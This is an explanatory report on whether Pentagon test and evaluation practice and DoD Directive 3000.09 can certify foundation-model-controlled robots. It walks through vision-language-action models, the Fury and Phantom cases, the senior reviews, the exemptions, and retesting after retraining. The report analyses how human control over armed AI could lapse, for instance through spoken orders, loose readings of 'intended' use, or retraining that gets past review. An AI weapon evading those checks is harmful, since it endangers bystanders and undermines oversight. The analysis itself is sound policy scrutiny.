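# Can military test and evaluation doctrine certify generalist foundation-model robots?

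## What is a generalist robot, and what would it mean to certify one?

A generalist robot is controlled by a foundation model and can attempt many tasks, including ones its makers did not specifically build or test it for. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as text, images and video from the internet, and then adapted to many uses, including today's chatbots. A robot controlled by one takes an order in ordinary language, receives images from its cameras and moves in response, even though no programmer wrote a routine for that order.

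Armed forces already have a procedure for deciding whether new equipment is fit to use. In the United States, the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; recent official documents call it the Department of War) relies on test and evaluation. Testers measure how a system performs, and evaluators judge what the measurements mean for its use. The procedure works best when someone has specified in advance what the system is for and where it will operate. That is hard to do for a robot that accepts any order, and it is an open question whether the Pentagon's methods can still justify approving one.

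One hypothetical example is a tracked robot with one mechanical arm, narrow enough to pass through a doorway and strong enough to carry 150 kilograms. An infantry platoon gives it spoken orders such as "Take this water to second squad and come back by the river road" or "Search the ground floor of the school and tell me if anyone is inside." It works on farm tracks, in woods, in villages and in apartment blocks, by day and night. Soldiers can bolt a machine gun to a powered mount on its back. The maker releases a retrained model every three months and also sells the same model for use in a truck-sized vehicle.

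The robot's everyday job is realistic. Ukraine's ground robots ran 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026). Most of the loads were ammunition, food, water and casualties. The count includes every unmanned ground vehicle, however it is steered, so it shows demand for the work but nothing about foundation models. The United States is further behind. According to Nexithon Technologies, the Army picked six companies in August 2026 to build prototypes for carrying supplies over the last stretch to the infantry, with an operational assessment due in early 2027.

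### How an order becomes a movement

For decades engineers have built self-driving machines as a chain of separate programs, which they call an autonomy stack. One program finds obstacles in the camera and laser data. Another estimates the robot's position on a map, a third plans a path, and a fourth converts the path into track speeds. Some of these programs may be neural networks, especially the one that detects objects. People can read the data that passes between the programs, so if the robot drives into a fence, a tester can check the logs to see whether the detector missed the fence or the planner drew a path through it. Each program can also have its own requirement, such as detecting a standing adult at 30 metres. The drawback is that an operator can order only what a programmer has provided for.

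Another design puts a language model on top of such a stack. The language model turns an order into a sequence of skills from a fixed menu, such as driving to a point, gripping an object or taking a photograph. Conventional software then performs each skill. The menu limits how the robot can move, and engineers can test every item on it. It does much less to limit what the robot can end up doing, because the robot could perform every skill correctly and still deliver ammunition to the wrong squad.

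A vision-language-action model works without the menu. As Flaherty explains in *Swarm control*, it takes video of the robot's surroundings and an instruction in words, and directly outputs commands for the robot to execute. In a typical version, software cuts each camera image into small patches and the instruction into fragments of words, then turns every patch and fragment into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes them together, so that the word "crate" affects which parts of the image influence the movement. The network then produces a short run of movements, often covering about a second, that specifies how far to turn each joint and how fast to drive each track. The robot carries out some or all of them, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle starts again.

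In symbols, the model is a probability distribution

π(a₁, …, aₖ | o, ℓ; θ)

where o stands for the current images and sensor readings, ℓ for the order, and a₁ to aₖ for the next k movements. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers train the model largely by imitation. People steer robots through tasks by remote control while a computer records the images, the order and the movements. An algorithm then changes θ until the recorded movements become probable, given the recorded images and orders. Earlier training on internet data gives θ a useful starting point, which is why a robot may respond correctly to "the red jerrycan" when no demonstration contained one.

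θ contains no line that reads "keep two metres away from people", so a tester who wants to know whether the robot keeps that distance has to run it in a sample of situations and measure. Because the model is a distribution, the same scene and instruction can also produce different movements on different runs, unless the developers fix the random element. The robot can still be tested, but the evidence must come mainly from its behaviour and only a little from inspecting its parts.

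### Four senses of "generalist"

Sellers use "general" for several different properties. FieldAI, an American software company, advertises its *Field Foundation Models* as one "brain" for robots of all shapes, with an expanding catalogue of missions and the ability to operate without prior maps or planned routes. Buyers also tend to get a fourth property, frequent retraining. A robot can have any of these properties without the others, and each makes a different part of testing harder.

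Open tasks leave the tester without a ready definition of success. For a robot that only hauls water, success means the right load reaches the right place on time and undamaged. For "search the ground floor", somebody has to decide whether the search includes locked cupboards, whether the robot may break a door, and what it should do if it finds a sleeping child. The orders can also be ambiguous, since "clear the room" means something different to a removal crew than to infantry.

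In an open environment, the pass mark may be clear even when the conditions are not. The robot must deliver the water, but through mud, smoke, a flooded underpass or a street that shelling has changed since the morning. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoid robots at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, gave the BBC a harder case: a robot that jumps through an unknown window, lands on uneven ground and must operate at once inside an unfamiliar building. According to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which cites that BBC report, Griffin added that soldiers can defeat AI systems by doing unusual things. An enemy who looks for conditions that the testers left out is a worse problem than weather, because weather does not react to the robot.

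When one model runs in many bodies, test results from one body may not fully apply to another. Suppose the platoon's robot stops safely for pedestrians in 500 trials. The truck-sized vehicle with the same model is heavier, takes longer to stop and carries its cameras higher, so only some of that evidence applies to it, and nobody can tell how much without further tests. FieldAI assigns balance, locomotion and manipulation to a separate layer specific to each body, and keeps the higher layers common. If this separation holds in practice, testers could reuse more of their results on the higher layers, but the company's product description gives no measurements showing whether it does.

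Retraining quickly makes test evidence out of date. When programmers change one module of a classical stack, testers can concentrate on that module and whatever depends on it. But retraining a network can shift any of its weights, so a model that has improved at stairs may have become worse at gates. When the maker releases a new version every three months, it will have replaced the tested model twice by the end of a six-month test campaign.

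The invented robot is general in all four senses. A buyer could make it less general in some of them, for instance by freezing the model for two years or allowing only a dozen kinds of order, but would give up part of what made the robot attractive.

### Scout AI's Fury and Foundation's Phantom

Scout AI, a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, launched publicly in April 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* (2025), the company then advertised several Defense Department contracts and a vision-language-action model called Fury that issues motor commands in real time. On 18 February 2026, Scout AI (2026) showed a film of Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones from a commander's plain-language order, and stated that the run involved no scripted control or manual operation.

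According to TechSpot's summary of a Wired report, an operator entered a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (weights) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the mission to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models issued their own commands to the drive and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which detonated an explosive charge against an unarmed truck, with no person intervening in real time.

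Scout AI calls Fury a vision-language-action model, but this arrangement resembles the planner design at least as much. Sacra's *Scout AI's Fury enables mixed fleets*, a piece of investor research, describes software that reads each vehicle's existing interface, sends the right native command and leaves the manufacturer's driving or flight software in place. This design matters more to a tester than the label does, because the flight software keeps whatever test record it already has and instruments at the interface can log every command Fury sends. However, Fury's learned software still handles finding the truck and releasing the charge.

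The demonstration is good evidence that a chain of foundation models can turn a spoken or typed instruction into an explosion, but a company film of one success cannot show how often the chain fails. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, considers such work necessary for American competitiveness but, TechSpot reports, says it is difficult to verify that the models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy, which means early 2027 at the soonest. The company has since raised more money, and Sacra puts its total disclosed funding at $115 million.

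The record of Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company that makes a humanoid robot called Phantom, is much harder to establish. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, wants humanoids that can walk into a building and go straight to a target. Pathak also said the company had built about ten robots so far, and spoke of deployments with the US Air Force. The control software, Cortex, combines a reasoning model trained on examples of particular tasks with a broader model trained on internet video and on data from the robot's own physical contacts. Foundation says an operator can give the robot a goal such as moving supplies or mapping a building.

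The company gained its military reputation from claims that it had run trials in Ukraine and had $24 million in Pentagon contracts. Several outlets repeated both claims in the spring of 2026, including Semafor and The Next Web, in *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. In November, *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), published by the local San Francisco outlet Focal News, contradicted these reports. A journalist who had travelled with the team told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. Michael LeBlanc, a cofounder, later conceded by email that there had been no demonstration and said he had not meant to imply otherwise.

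That report is unsigned and no other report corroborates it, but it cites a named witness, a named organisation and a cofounder's own words, whereas the accounts of trials come from the company. The trials are best treated as unconfirmed, and the hardware is a further reason to doubt them. According to Humanoid Guide, the Phantom MK-1 that the BBC saw had no battery and no protection against dust or water, and it could not get up after a fall. If the units that Foundation sent towards Ukraine had the same limits, they could not have made supply runs.

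The amount of federal money awarded to Foundation is also disputed. Focal News reported that federal spending records show no $24 million award to the company, but do show four contracts totaling $3.22 million for its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) still gives the figure as $24 million and traces it to the purchase of Boardwalk. Even if that figure is correct, the money was a research agreement rather than a production order, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*.

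Foundation was struggling as a business by late 2026. It missed payroll on 30 October, as Wilkins reports from CNBC, and in December LeBlanc sued it over his dismissal and unpaid wages, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). In a release dated 7 December, Foundation Future Industries expressed confidence in its defence and announced that it had launched a stronger robot, the Phantom MK2, in November. Cortex II, the software meant to take instructions in plain language and learn new skills by demonstration, is still to come. Foundation is thus selling the robot's body before finishing the software that would make it a generalist. If Cortex II works as described, users could teach the robot new skills, and the robot in service would diverge from the one that testers examined.

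### What testers check

Testers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it serves its purpose in real use. If the invented robot's specification requires it to stop whenever a person comes within two metres, engineers can verify this on a test track with dummies and volunteers. But the robot might fail validation in a crowded village because it stops every few seconds and never delivers the water. Open-ended orders make both harder, because verification requires a specification and validation requires a purpose that somebody can name before the test.

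The Pentagon also divides testing by stage. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design, usually under controlled conditions and often on one component at a time. In operational testing, which comes later, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions before the service fields it. For the invented robot, that would mean an ordinary infantry platoon, tired and short of time, giving orders in its own slang while another unit plays the enemy. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the programmes it judges, oversees this stage.

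Both stages need an operational envelope, which is the stated range of tasks, places, conditions and adversary actions within which testers examine a system and officials approve it. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call this the "operational design domain". A narrow envelope for the invented robot might be to carry up to 150 kilograms on unpaved roads, at no more than 10 kilometres an hour, by day or night, in rain but not in snow, with the enemy jamming its radio. Testers can choose trials from that range. An envelope that reads "assist the platoon as ordered" gives them almost nothing to sample from, because it describes what the platoon wants without specifying the tasks or conditions.

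### What officials sign

Certification here means an official finding, based on evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The US military has no single certificate for robots. Different officials make different findings, and a system may need several.

| Finding | Who makes it | What it settles | The invented robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety release | In the Army, the Army Test and Evaluation Command | Whether soldiers may operate the system in a given test or training event, and under what precautions | Needs one before soldiers handle it |
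| Airworthiness | The airworthiness authority of the service concerned | Whether a particular aircraft design can take off, fly and land safely within set limits | Does not need it; drones like those in the Fury demonstration would |
| Operational test report | The service's test agency and, for programmes under its oversight, DOT&E | Whether typical users can accomplish their missions with the system, and whether it is dependable enough for service | Needs one if the Army buys it through a regular programme |
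| Legal review | Military or Defense Department lawyers | Whether a weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war | Needs one for the armed version |
| Senior review | Three top Pentagon officials | Whether certain autonomous weapons may enter development and, later, the field | May need one for the armed version |

These findings require different amounts of advance knowledge about how the robot will be used. The authority behind a safety release does not need to know every order the robot might receive, because it can compensate with precautions such as keeping everyone 20 metres away, keeping a hand on the stop button and staying off public roads. Precautions help less with an operational test report, because its verdict concerns missions, and testers must choose which missions to run. Lawyers reviewing the armed version need to know its intended use, which is hard to describe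 if the robot is meant to do whatever the platoon leader asks. A generalist robot might therefore obtain its safety release with little difficulty and then stall at a later finding.

An operational test report also differs from permission to field a system. DOT&E can report that a system performed badly, and acquisition officials may still field it, with or without restrictions. A favourable report covers only the configuration and use that the testers examined.

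Soldiers could fit the machine gun to the invented robot in a few minutes without changing its model's weights. Because they have that option, lawyers must review the robot. The three senior officials may also have to review it, depending mainly on whether an operator selects each target or the robot can select targets itself once switched on.

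## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 require, and which robots does it cover?

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can carry out some or all of an attack without a person steering them. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a version from November 2012. The directive requires senior review of some weapons and imposes testing duties on a much larger set.

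The 2023 version of the directive is the one to use for now, although an update is overdue. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September. Searches up to 6 December found no published update, but one may exist out of public view. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public.

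The directive does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Officials often say it does, as a Defense Department official did in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that this requirement "doesn't even exist". The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

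The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and its meaning can vary between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise some of this judgment well before the weapon fires, by deciding where, when and why to send it, even if nobody then picks the individual targets.

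### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (engaging a target means using force against it). Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised".

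A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and guide the munition to the target.

The 2023 text defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes and types. An operator who sends a drone against the six tanks beside a certain bridge has therefore selected its targets, while one who sends it against any tank of a given model has left the selection to the drone. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

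### Testing duties and "sufficient confidence"

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. The service that owns the weapon must verify and validate its hardware and software, and must put the whole system through realistic developmental and operational testing. The analysis must include "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when a complex system operates in complex surroundings. Testers must also check the weapon repeatedly for vulnerabilities to cyberattack.

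For weapons that contain AI, testers must also verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. After the initial operational test, the service must collect data and retest whatever it changes.

This work should show that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It should also show that the weapon completes an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or breaks off or seeks the operator's input if it cannot, and that it is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. A tester could check the time and area limits fairly directly on the armed version of the invented robot, by ordering it to stay inside a walled yard for ten minutes and seeing whether it does. "As anticipated"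 is harder to test, because somebody must first have anticipated how the robot should carry out each order.

In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), these measures were to "ensure" such results, whereas in the 2023 text they "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch also considers it weaker and notes that the new phrase occurs six times. The softening is incomplete, because Section 3 still begins its list of duties with the words "to ensure". The new wording also describes testing more accurately, because a finite set of trials can give evidence for some degree of confidence but can't ensure that a weapon will behave well in the next situation.

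The directive sets no numerical standard for "sufficient", such as a maximum rate of wrongful attacks or a level of statistical confidence. The plans that officials approve before development must aim for a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a machine gun needs better evidence than a radio jammer. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. One under secretary must also oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be. Until someone sets those thresholds, the officials who sign decide what is acceptable, and different officials could reach different answers from the same test results.

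### The two senior reviews

Certain autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first approval, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. A working group drawn from these officials' offices, the department's lawyers, its AI office, DOT&E and the Joint Staff advises them but does not make the decisions.

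The officials must verify seven points at each review. Some points from the first review are stricter in the second, as this comparison of the Department of Defense lists shows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the way planners expect to use the weapon | Demonstrations with the interface, training and tactics have shown that people can exercise it and use the weapon lawfully |
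| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended time, area and other limits, or stops or asks | No separate point |
| Bystanders and other non-targets | The design and the planned use take account of the risk to them | No separate point |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
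| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and have shown that developers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate point | Operators and commanders have adequate material, use it and know the system's limits |
| Interface | No separate point | Trained operators can understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
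| AI ethics principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The two lists in the 2012 directive had five and six points. The 2023 version added the point on non-targets, the two on AI ethics, and the requirements for quick correction and for monitoring changes after fielding. It also added geographic limits to the existing time limits. Scharre infers that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space.

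Much of the first review concerns designs and plans, which suits a weapon whose designers can explain its targeting logic on paper. But nobody can measure how a foundation model behaves towards bystanders until it has been trained, and the risk to bystanders is a separate item only in the first review's list. Officials would presumably see evidence about this risk in the test results and the legal review before fielding, but the directive does not require them to verify it again as a separate item.

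For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision that launches full engineering work. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Laboratory work and field experiments before then need no senior approval, as Horowitz told reporters in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is officially a prototype. The Army could therefore experiment with an armed generalist robot for years without a senior review, but it would need one before sending the same prototype to a platoon in combat.

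### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not cover some equipment, including cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and unarmed platforms. Neither the senior review nor the testing requirements of Section 3 apply to these.

Other weapons fall under the directive and its testing duties but skip the senior review. They are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
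- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel (equipment as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that target materiel in defence of deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody on board;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

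The 2023 directive added the exemption for vehicles with nobody on board, and it comes close to covering the hypothetical robot. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. Because an enemy might attack the robot, its owners could give it an autonomous gun to defend itself without senior approval, provided the gun targets only equipment. He said that almost any weapon on a robot in enemy territory could count as "defending" it, and that equipment such as enemy tanks usually has people inside. Scharre noted that this exemption lacks the limit to sudden or massed attacks that applies to the defence of bases and crewed vehicles.

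The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text joined the three officials who may request a waiver with "and", while the 2023 text uses "or", so Scharre concludes that any one of them can now request it alone. The old text also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, and the new text drops that statement. This may matter less than it seems, because a separate paragraph of the Department of Defense directive still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver covers only the senior review and its guidelines. By the same reasoning, the testing duties in Section 3 still apply under a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

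### The invented robot on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. Whether the same robot running the same model needs that review depends on its job.

Suppose first that it has no gun, and the platoon leader orders it to search the ground floor of a school and report whether anyone is inside. The chart starts with a proposed weapon system, so it does not cover the unarmed robot. The robot still needs a safety release and perhaps an operational test report, but nothing in Directive 3000.09 applies to it or its software, even when its mistakes can kill. For example, the robot could overlook two people in a back room and report that the building is empty, and the platoon could then fire into the school.

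Now the soldiers bolt on the machine gun. A sergeant watches the camera feed on a tablet, taps on a man with a rocket launcher and confirms, and the robot aims and fires. This is semi-autonomous use. On the chart, a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system" goes straight to the ordinary purchasing rules. The robot must still undergo the tests in Section 3 and a legal review. Pentagon purchasing guidance must also require the programme to document why it needs no senior approval, once before formal development and once before fielding.

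Spoken orders make this case less clear. If the sergeant instead says "Shoot the man with the launcher", the model has to match those words to someone in the picture. There may be two men, one with a launcher and one with a length of drainpipe, and the model's match determines which one is shot. The 2023 glossary defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, while the 2012 glossary defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The sergeant plausibly selected the target under the 2012 wording by determining that the man with the launcher should be shot, but one can argue that the robot selected him under the 2023 wording because it identified him. Requiring the sergeant to confirm the chosen man on a tablet would remove the doubt. The order "Shoot anyone who comes out of that door" describes a class of people, so it does not meet the definition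 of a specific target group.

Finally, the platoon leader orders the armed robot to clear the ground floor by itself. It moves from room to room, decides who is an enemy and fires. It now selects targets, so it is an autonomous weapon. The exemptions for defence do not apply because its targets are people, and the exemption for non-lethal force does not cover a machine gun. The robot needs both senior reviews if the department develops and then fields it. The text suggests that a finished armed robot bought from a company might need only the review before fielding, but it does not spell that case out. These requirements would be the same if a soldier had a button to stop the robot.

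The platoon might also want the gun to shoot down small drones that attack the robot on a supply run. With an operator supervising, that use probably falls under the exemption for defending vehicles with nobody on board, so the robot could select those targets itself without senior review. But the exemption would cover only that use, and the weapon needs the reviews as soon as clearing buildings is also an intended use.

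### What "intended" has to carry

The intended use changes between the sergeant's tap and the order to clear the building, but the gun and the model's weights stay the same. The directive relies heavily on intended use. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only selected targets, while its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "can" do. A robot that can pick its own targets, but whose owners intend never to let it, meets both definitions as written. Under the flow chart, intention decides which one applies.

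Whether a weapon already in service counts as autonomous can depend on how it is operated. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack, so the military uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A weapon's actual use can also differ from its intended use. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone states that an operator is meant to carry out its strikes. But after a 2021 UN report described the drone's use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked without a data link to any operator and was fully autonomous there, which the manufacturer disputes.

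Relying on intention makes sense because a rule based purely on what the hardware can do might cover many homing missiles, along with almost any robot that has a camera and a gun mount. These missiles find a target by themselves after launch, and crews keep them semi-autonomous by firing them where only the chosen target is likely to be in view. The directive also reinforces intention by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without the required specific approval. If a platoon leader orders an exempt robot to clear a building without that approval, the commander responsible for the robot's use is accountable for the breach.

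On older weapons, however, the intended level of autonomy usually corresponds to a mode built into the weapon. The Navy's Aegis air defence system and the Army's Patriot have distinct modes with different degrees of autonomy, and Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring review for any weapon that has an autonomous mode. A reviewer can find such a mode in the manual, and a tester can try to enter it. On the invented robot, the "mode" may be only a spoken order. The maker never had to build a clearing mode, because the robot's general ability to obey orders lets it obey "clear the ground floor". A programme could then truthfully state that it intends only semi-autonomous use, even though a lieutenant under fire could make the robot act autonomously by giving that order.

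A programme can build the intention into hardware again by adding an electronic lock, outside the model, that releases the trigger only after an operator has confirmed a particular target on the screen. Testers could examine the lock separately, whatever the model has learned, and the claim of semi-autonomous use would no longer depend on the lieutenant's restraint. The directive supports this approach by requiring interfaces to make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, but it does not require a lock. The 2012 text also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 text drops that requirement, but a robot designed to start choosing targets when its radio fails would still be hard to describe as "only intended" for semi-autonomous use.

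### When the model changes

The maker of the hypothetical robot releases a retrained model every three months, so the rules on changes apply soon after approval. One rule covers the senior review, and another covers testing.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and the differences take it outside the scope of the approval. Whether a change requires a new review therefore depends heavily on how officials worded the approval. Scharre calls the addition of this test particularly consequential because the 2012 text gave no guidance about which modifications required a new approval.

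The glossary does not define "algorithms", so it is unclear whether retraining alone changes them. On a narrow reading, the algorithm is the network's structure and the program that runs it. Retraining alters only the weights, θ, so it would not require a new review. On a broader reading, the algorithm is whatever turns camera images and orders into movements, including θ, which changes with every release. The broader reading fits the directive's purpose better because the weights determine whom the robot shoots, but it still leaves open how much change is substantial.

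Engineers could try to measure the difference. Let A be the approved model and B the retrained one, and give both the same set of recorded scenes and orders. Their disagreement rate is

D = (number of scenes in which A and B make different decisions) / (total number of scenes)

If A and B differ in 20 scenes out of 10,000, D is 0.2 per cent. Nobody would call B a substantially different weapon if those scenes concern which side of a puddle to drive on. But if B aims at children carrying sticks in all 20 and A does not, they differ in the respect that matters most. D is useful only after someone has decided which differences count and collected scenes that would reveal them, and the directive has no guidance on how to do either.

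Officials can avoid the problem by wording the approval broadly or narrowly, but both options have drawbacks. Approving the robot "with the manufacturer's current and future models" arguably keeps later releases within scope, but it also approves software that does not yet exist. If officials instead approve one fixed set of weights, they know what they approved, but each release may need a new review before formal development and another before fielding, so four releases a year could mean up to eight reviews a year for a single robot. A sensible approval would fall between the two, perhaps allowing retrained models that pass an agreed set of tests, which the text does not rule out.

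The testing rule is older and more technical. Changes made after the initial operational test must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The tests have to identify any new "operating states", which the glossary defines as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state gets additional testing. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can pass from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

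These ideas suit conventional software well. For example, the matrix below describes a simple automatic gun with four states. Each row is the current state, each column is the next state, and an entry is 1 if the program allows that step and 0 if it doesn't.

| From / to | Safe | Search | Track | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
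| Fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 0 where the Search row meets the Fire column means the gun cannot fire before it has tracked something. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code. If the maker adds a fifth state for reloading, the matrix grows from 16 entries to 25, and the testers know to examine the nine new entries and any old ones the maker changed.

A neural network has no such list. On a literal reading of the definition, the millions of numbers inside the running network would count as its state, since they form a vector that reflects its status. But those numbers change with every camera image, so the robot would enter new states all day, and no test campaign could treat each as a separate case. Counting only the switches around the network, such as power on, gun locked and gun unlocked, would give a short list. But that list would stay the same after a retraining that taught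 the robot to mistake crutches for rifles, so there would be no new state to report despite the dangerous change.

A third way is to define states by behaviour. Testers watch the robot, label what it is doing as searching, tracking or firing, and estimate how often one behaviour follows another. Each entry in the matrix then becomes a probability,

pᵢⱼ = P(next behaviour is j | current behaviour is i, images o, order ℓ; θ)

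This makes the matrix usable again, but its entries now depend on the scene, the order and the weights, so retraining can shift all of them at once. The 0 between Search and Fire, which followed from the simple gun's code, is for the network only an estimate from a sample of trials, and a run of trials without a premature shot does not prove that the probability is zero. A lock outside the network could restore a true 0 for that one step.

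Retraining falls under the testing rule even though the idea of states fits it badly. The rule begins with "any further changes to the system", which plainly includes new weights. The Congressional Research Service also reads it that way, and gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require a weapon to be retested. The amount of retesting remains open. The 2012 text prescribed a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to catch anything that a change has broken. The 2023 text instead calls for the "best-available" methods and leaves more to the direction of DOT&E. Scharre welcomes the flexibility because the technology moves fast. For a generalist robot, the retest could be anything from an overnight simulator run to a new field trial with troops.

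The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. Foundation models look well suited to this. If a platoon reports that the robot treats crutches as rifles, the maker can gather pictures of people on crutches, train the model further and send out new weights, perhaps within days. But retraining the model brings back the duty to retest and possibly the duty to review. The directive sets no time limit for the correction and no minimum for the retest, so a programme under pressure can meet the demand for speed by doing less retesting.

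### Disputes over the text and its definitions

Analysts disagree more about the directive's purpose than its contents. In Scharre's view, the 2012 version described a review without explaining how to start one, and the 2023 version adds an office to apply to, a working group to consult and a chart to follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was probably meant to tell commanders and project managers that they can proceed, now that they know which criteria they must meet.

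Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that operate without meaningful human control, and the directive prohibits neither. The group also criticises the directive's waiver, its failure to define "appropriate" and the secrecy about which weapons officials have reviewed. These are serious objections to the directive as a limit on weapons. The secrecy also matters for certification, because outsiders cannot learn what level of evidence satisfied officials in earlier cases.

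Human Rights Watch's criticism of the new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker, because the 2023 definition, like the old one, includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The term used to mean force "resulting in damage" to persons or objects that operators did not intend as targets, and it now means force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out harm to people whom the weapon never aimed at. But if the invented robot fired at a gunman and the bullets passed through a plaster wall into a family, the harm to the family would still count if it went beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed.

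The update ordered in June 2026 has shifted the debate to the directive's definitions. A Just Security article argues that the Pentagon should keep the categories but clarify their limits, especially what counts as a specific target group. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks believed to have belonged to the formation. The article also suggests that the directive leaves unclear whether a class such as "any armored vehicle" could be specific enough, although the 2023 glossary already rules out general classes and types. The scattered group is a real problem, and the invented robot would face it too if a sergeant selected three armed men in a courtyard and the robot followed them into a house where other people live. The robot would still be pursuing selected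 targets only if it could tell the three men from the residents, and no definition can establish that without a test.

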